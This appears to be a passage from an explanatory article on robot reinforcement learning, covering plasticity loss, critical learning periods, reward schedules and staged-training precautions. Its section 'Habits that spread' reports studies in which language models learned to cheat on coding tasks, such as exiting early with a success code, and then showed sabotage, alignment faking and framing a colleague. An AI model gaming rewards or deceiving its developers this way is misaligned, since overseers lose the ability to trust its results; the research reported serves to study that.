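A network's *plasticity* is its ability to go on learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by giving a copy of the network a new fitting problem and a fixed number of training steps:

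plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, plasticity is 0.8. The researchers trained SAC on three simulated robots (a walker, a four-legged runner and a humanoid) and added noise to the robots' sensor readings or actions. On the two harder tasks, plasticity fell most very early in training, and sensor noise made the fall worse. Across all three tasks combined, the advantage of resets over plain SAC also grew with sensor noise.

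After each reset, the drop in plasticity was smaller than the one before. Each new network started with more experience in its buffer, which fits the idea that the drops come from training on too little experience. The most serious failure was again exploding value estimates, and under heavy noise the four-legged runner did not recover from them. On the walker's task, the easiest of the three, sensor noise instead made the network more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp used five runs per setting and put noise in the sensors and movements, not in the reward, so their results are only indirect evidence about early reward errors.

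Exploration may matter here too. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of random variation in a policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, over long periods of training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of changing tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), includes a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to keep walking as the ground's friction changes. The proposed remedy, *continual backpropagation*, repeatedly resets a small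 number of little-used units.

Plasticity loss makes an early error harder to correct if designers discover it late. It should also make a late error less harmful, because the network learns it less readily. *AltNet* (2025) notes that nobody has identified the precise cause of plasticity loss, and that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. These drops are harmless in simulation, but one could make a robot carrying dishes break them. One alternative is to keep several networks and reset one at a time.

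Research on image recognition comes closer to testing whether the timing of an error matters. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), researchers trained networks on blurred images and then switched to sharp ones. Blur did the most lasting harm during the early phase of rapid learning, and little or none if it came later. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same sensitivity to timing in much simpler networks, and the effect was stronger in deeper ones.

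But the 2017 experiments found no such period for higher-level changes, such as turning the images upside down or swapping their labels. A wrong reward is more like a swapped label than a blurred image, because the robot still perceives the world accurately. This counts against the idea that early reward errors permanently damage a network. A punished robot may still fail to recover, though, because unlike an image classifier, it can avoid the examples that would correct it.

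### The order of rewards

In *developmental training*, a robot starts with a few skills and builds later ones on them, as a child does. A poor early skill can limit every skill that depends on it. If a robot learns a grip that works 60 per cent of the time instead of one that works 90 per cent of the time, it will succeed a third less often at every later task that begins with that grip. Even correct rewards for the later tasks may strengthen the poor grip, because the robot uses it before each success.

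Designers can also choose when to introduce each reward. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, compared sparse rewards with dense ones, which also reward the robot for getting closer to its goal. The dense rewards were potential-based, so they didn't change the best policy. On a simulated UR5 robot arm that had to reach a target, the results were:

| Reward schedule | Share of training with dense rewards | Score |
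|---|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 0% | 0 |
| Dense throughout | 100% | 64.2 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 1/12 of training | 92% | 65.5 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 2/12 | 83% | 65.7 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 3/12 | 75% | 94.2 |
| Dense, then sparse after 1/12, 2/12 or 3/12 | 8–25% | 0 |

Park and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards should come first. The comparison with the reverse order is weak evidence for this, because the reverse-order groups had dense rewards for at most a quarter of their training. The comparison with dense rewards throughout is fairer, but only one of the three switching times made a clear difference in it. On a simulated lunar lander, switching after 2/12 of training gave a much lower average than dense rewards throughout, though results varied very widely between runs.

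The arm that had only sparse rewards never succeeded, so the arms that started with sparse rewards probably received little or no reward in that phase. They mostly moved about and filled the replay buffer. If that is why the best schedule worked, its benefit came from collecting varied experience before training hard on any goal. That would also fit what Hussing and colleagues found about poorly covered actions.

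### Habits that spread

A robot might also carry an early habit of reward hacking into unrelated tasks. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from language models. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They told a model how to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme, where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a code that means "success".

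The model learned to cheat, as expected. The researchers then gave it six tests of other misbehaviour, and found that it also attempted sabotage, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. Later safety training with ordinary chat questions improved its behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model was carrying out tasks. Three measures worked:

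- preventing the cheating in the first place;
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, known as *inoculation prompting*.

With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other bad behavior. One explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to disobey.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. The cheating spread to other misbehaviour much less consistently. In the worst of the runs that used documents alone, misbehaviour averaged 12.8 per cent across the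 six tests, but nearly all of that came from one test, about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65 per cent.

The documents may have caused part of the effect. In two of the four models, misbehaviour increased after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on many kinds of hackable programming tasks without the documents, learned to cheat often but showed almost no other misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting gave unclear results, and models trained with such prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests.

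Models also differ in how far cheating spreads within programming. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. A tendency to cheat on one problem carried over to others much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

None of this shows that a robot's habits would spread in the same way. They could spread only if one network controlled many tasks and learning to cheat on one changed something the network uses for the others. That can't happen in the five-cell robot's table, because each entry is separate. It might happen in a vision-language-action model, since one network handles every instruction and may have learned from text that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. Designers could test a simpler kind of spread by training an arm with a judge that accepts the wrong drawer, then checking whether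 the arm also picks up the wrong cup.

### When later training overwrites early behaviour

Robots often unlearn early lessons. The iCub switched from "yellow" to "orange" when its tutor changed the correct answer, and Evans's foraging robot stopped approaching food almost as soon as it became poison. Both robots were still performing the old behaviour when the feedback changed, so they received evidence of the change, but a robot that has learned to avoid something doesn't get that evidence.

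Behaviour that disappears can also return. Golechha and colleagues saw one model learn to cheat and then stop. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero, and then the models learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation for this. A designer who sees a bad habit disappear during training should therefore keep testing for it.

Starting from human demonstrations reduces the risk from early rewards, because the robot already succeeds some of the time. Penalizing the robot during training for departing far from its starting policy also helps. Suppose a robot has learned two grips from demonstrations and uses each half the time, and a faulty judge gives one grip a reward of 1 and the other 0. Under the formula that Luo and colleagues used for such training, with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.5, the best policy still uses the underrated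 grip in 12 per cent of attempts. If the judge is then repaired, the robot has enough new experience of that grip to recover. However, the penalty also preserves mistakes learned from the demonstrations, so designers need to worry about those early lessons.

### Rules for training in stages

These results suggest several precautions for designers who train robots in stages:

1. Test punishment signals before the first practice session. Press the bumper and bend each joint towards its limit, and check the number that the learner receives. A false punishment is most likely to remove a good action when the robot has little other experience of it.
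2. Retry abandoned actions. Keep a record of actions that the robot dropped after only a few tries, and test them again in simulation or at low speed. Leave out any that could break the robot or hurt someone.
3. Collect varied experience before training hard on it. Use few updates per step at first, and watch the value estimates. If no reward is above 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no return can be above 100, so an average estimate of 500 means that learning has gone wrong.
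4. Store the sensor recordings as well as the rewards. If the reward function turns out to be wrong, recompute the stored rewards before resetting the network. Otherwise the new network will learn from the same false rewards.
5. Try different reward schedules in simulation. A period of sparse rewards before dense ones may help, but the best switching time varied between tasks.
6. Check each skill before building on it. Include situations where the intended behaviour and a likely shortcut lead to different results, such as a drawer task in which the target is sometimes on top.
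7. Keep a copy of the policy from before reward training. If the robot picks up a bad habit, its designers can then go back to a policy that already works some of the time, instead of to random weights.
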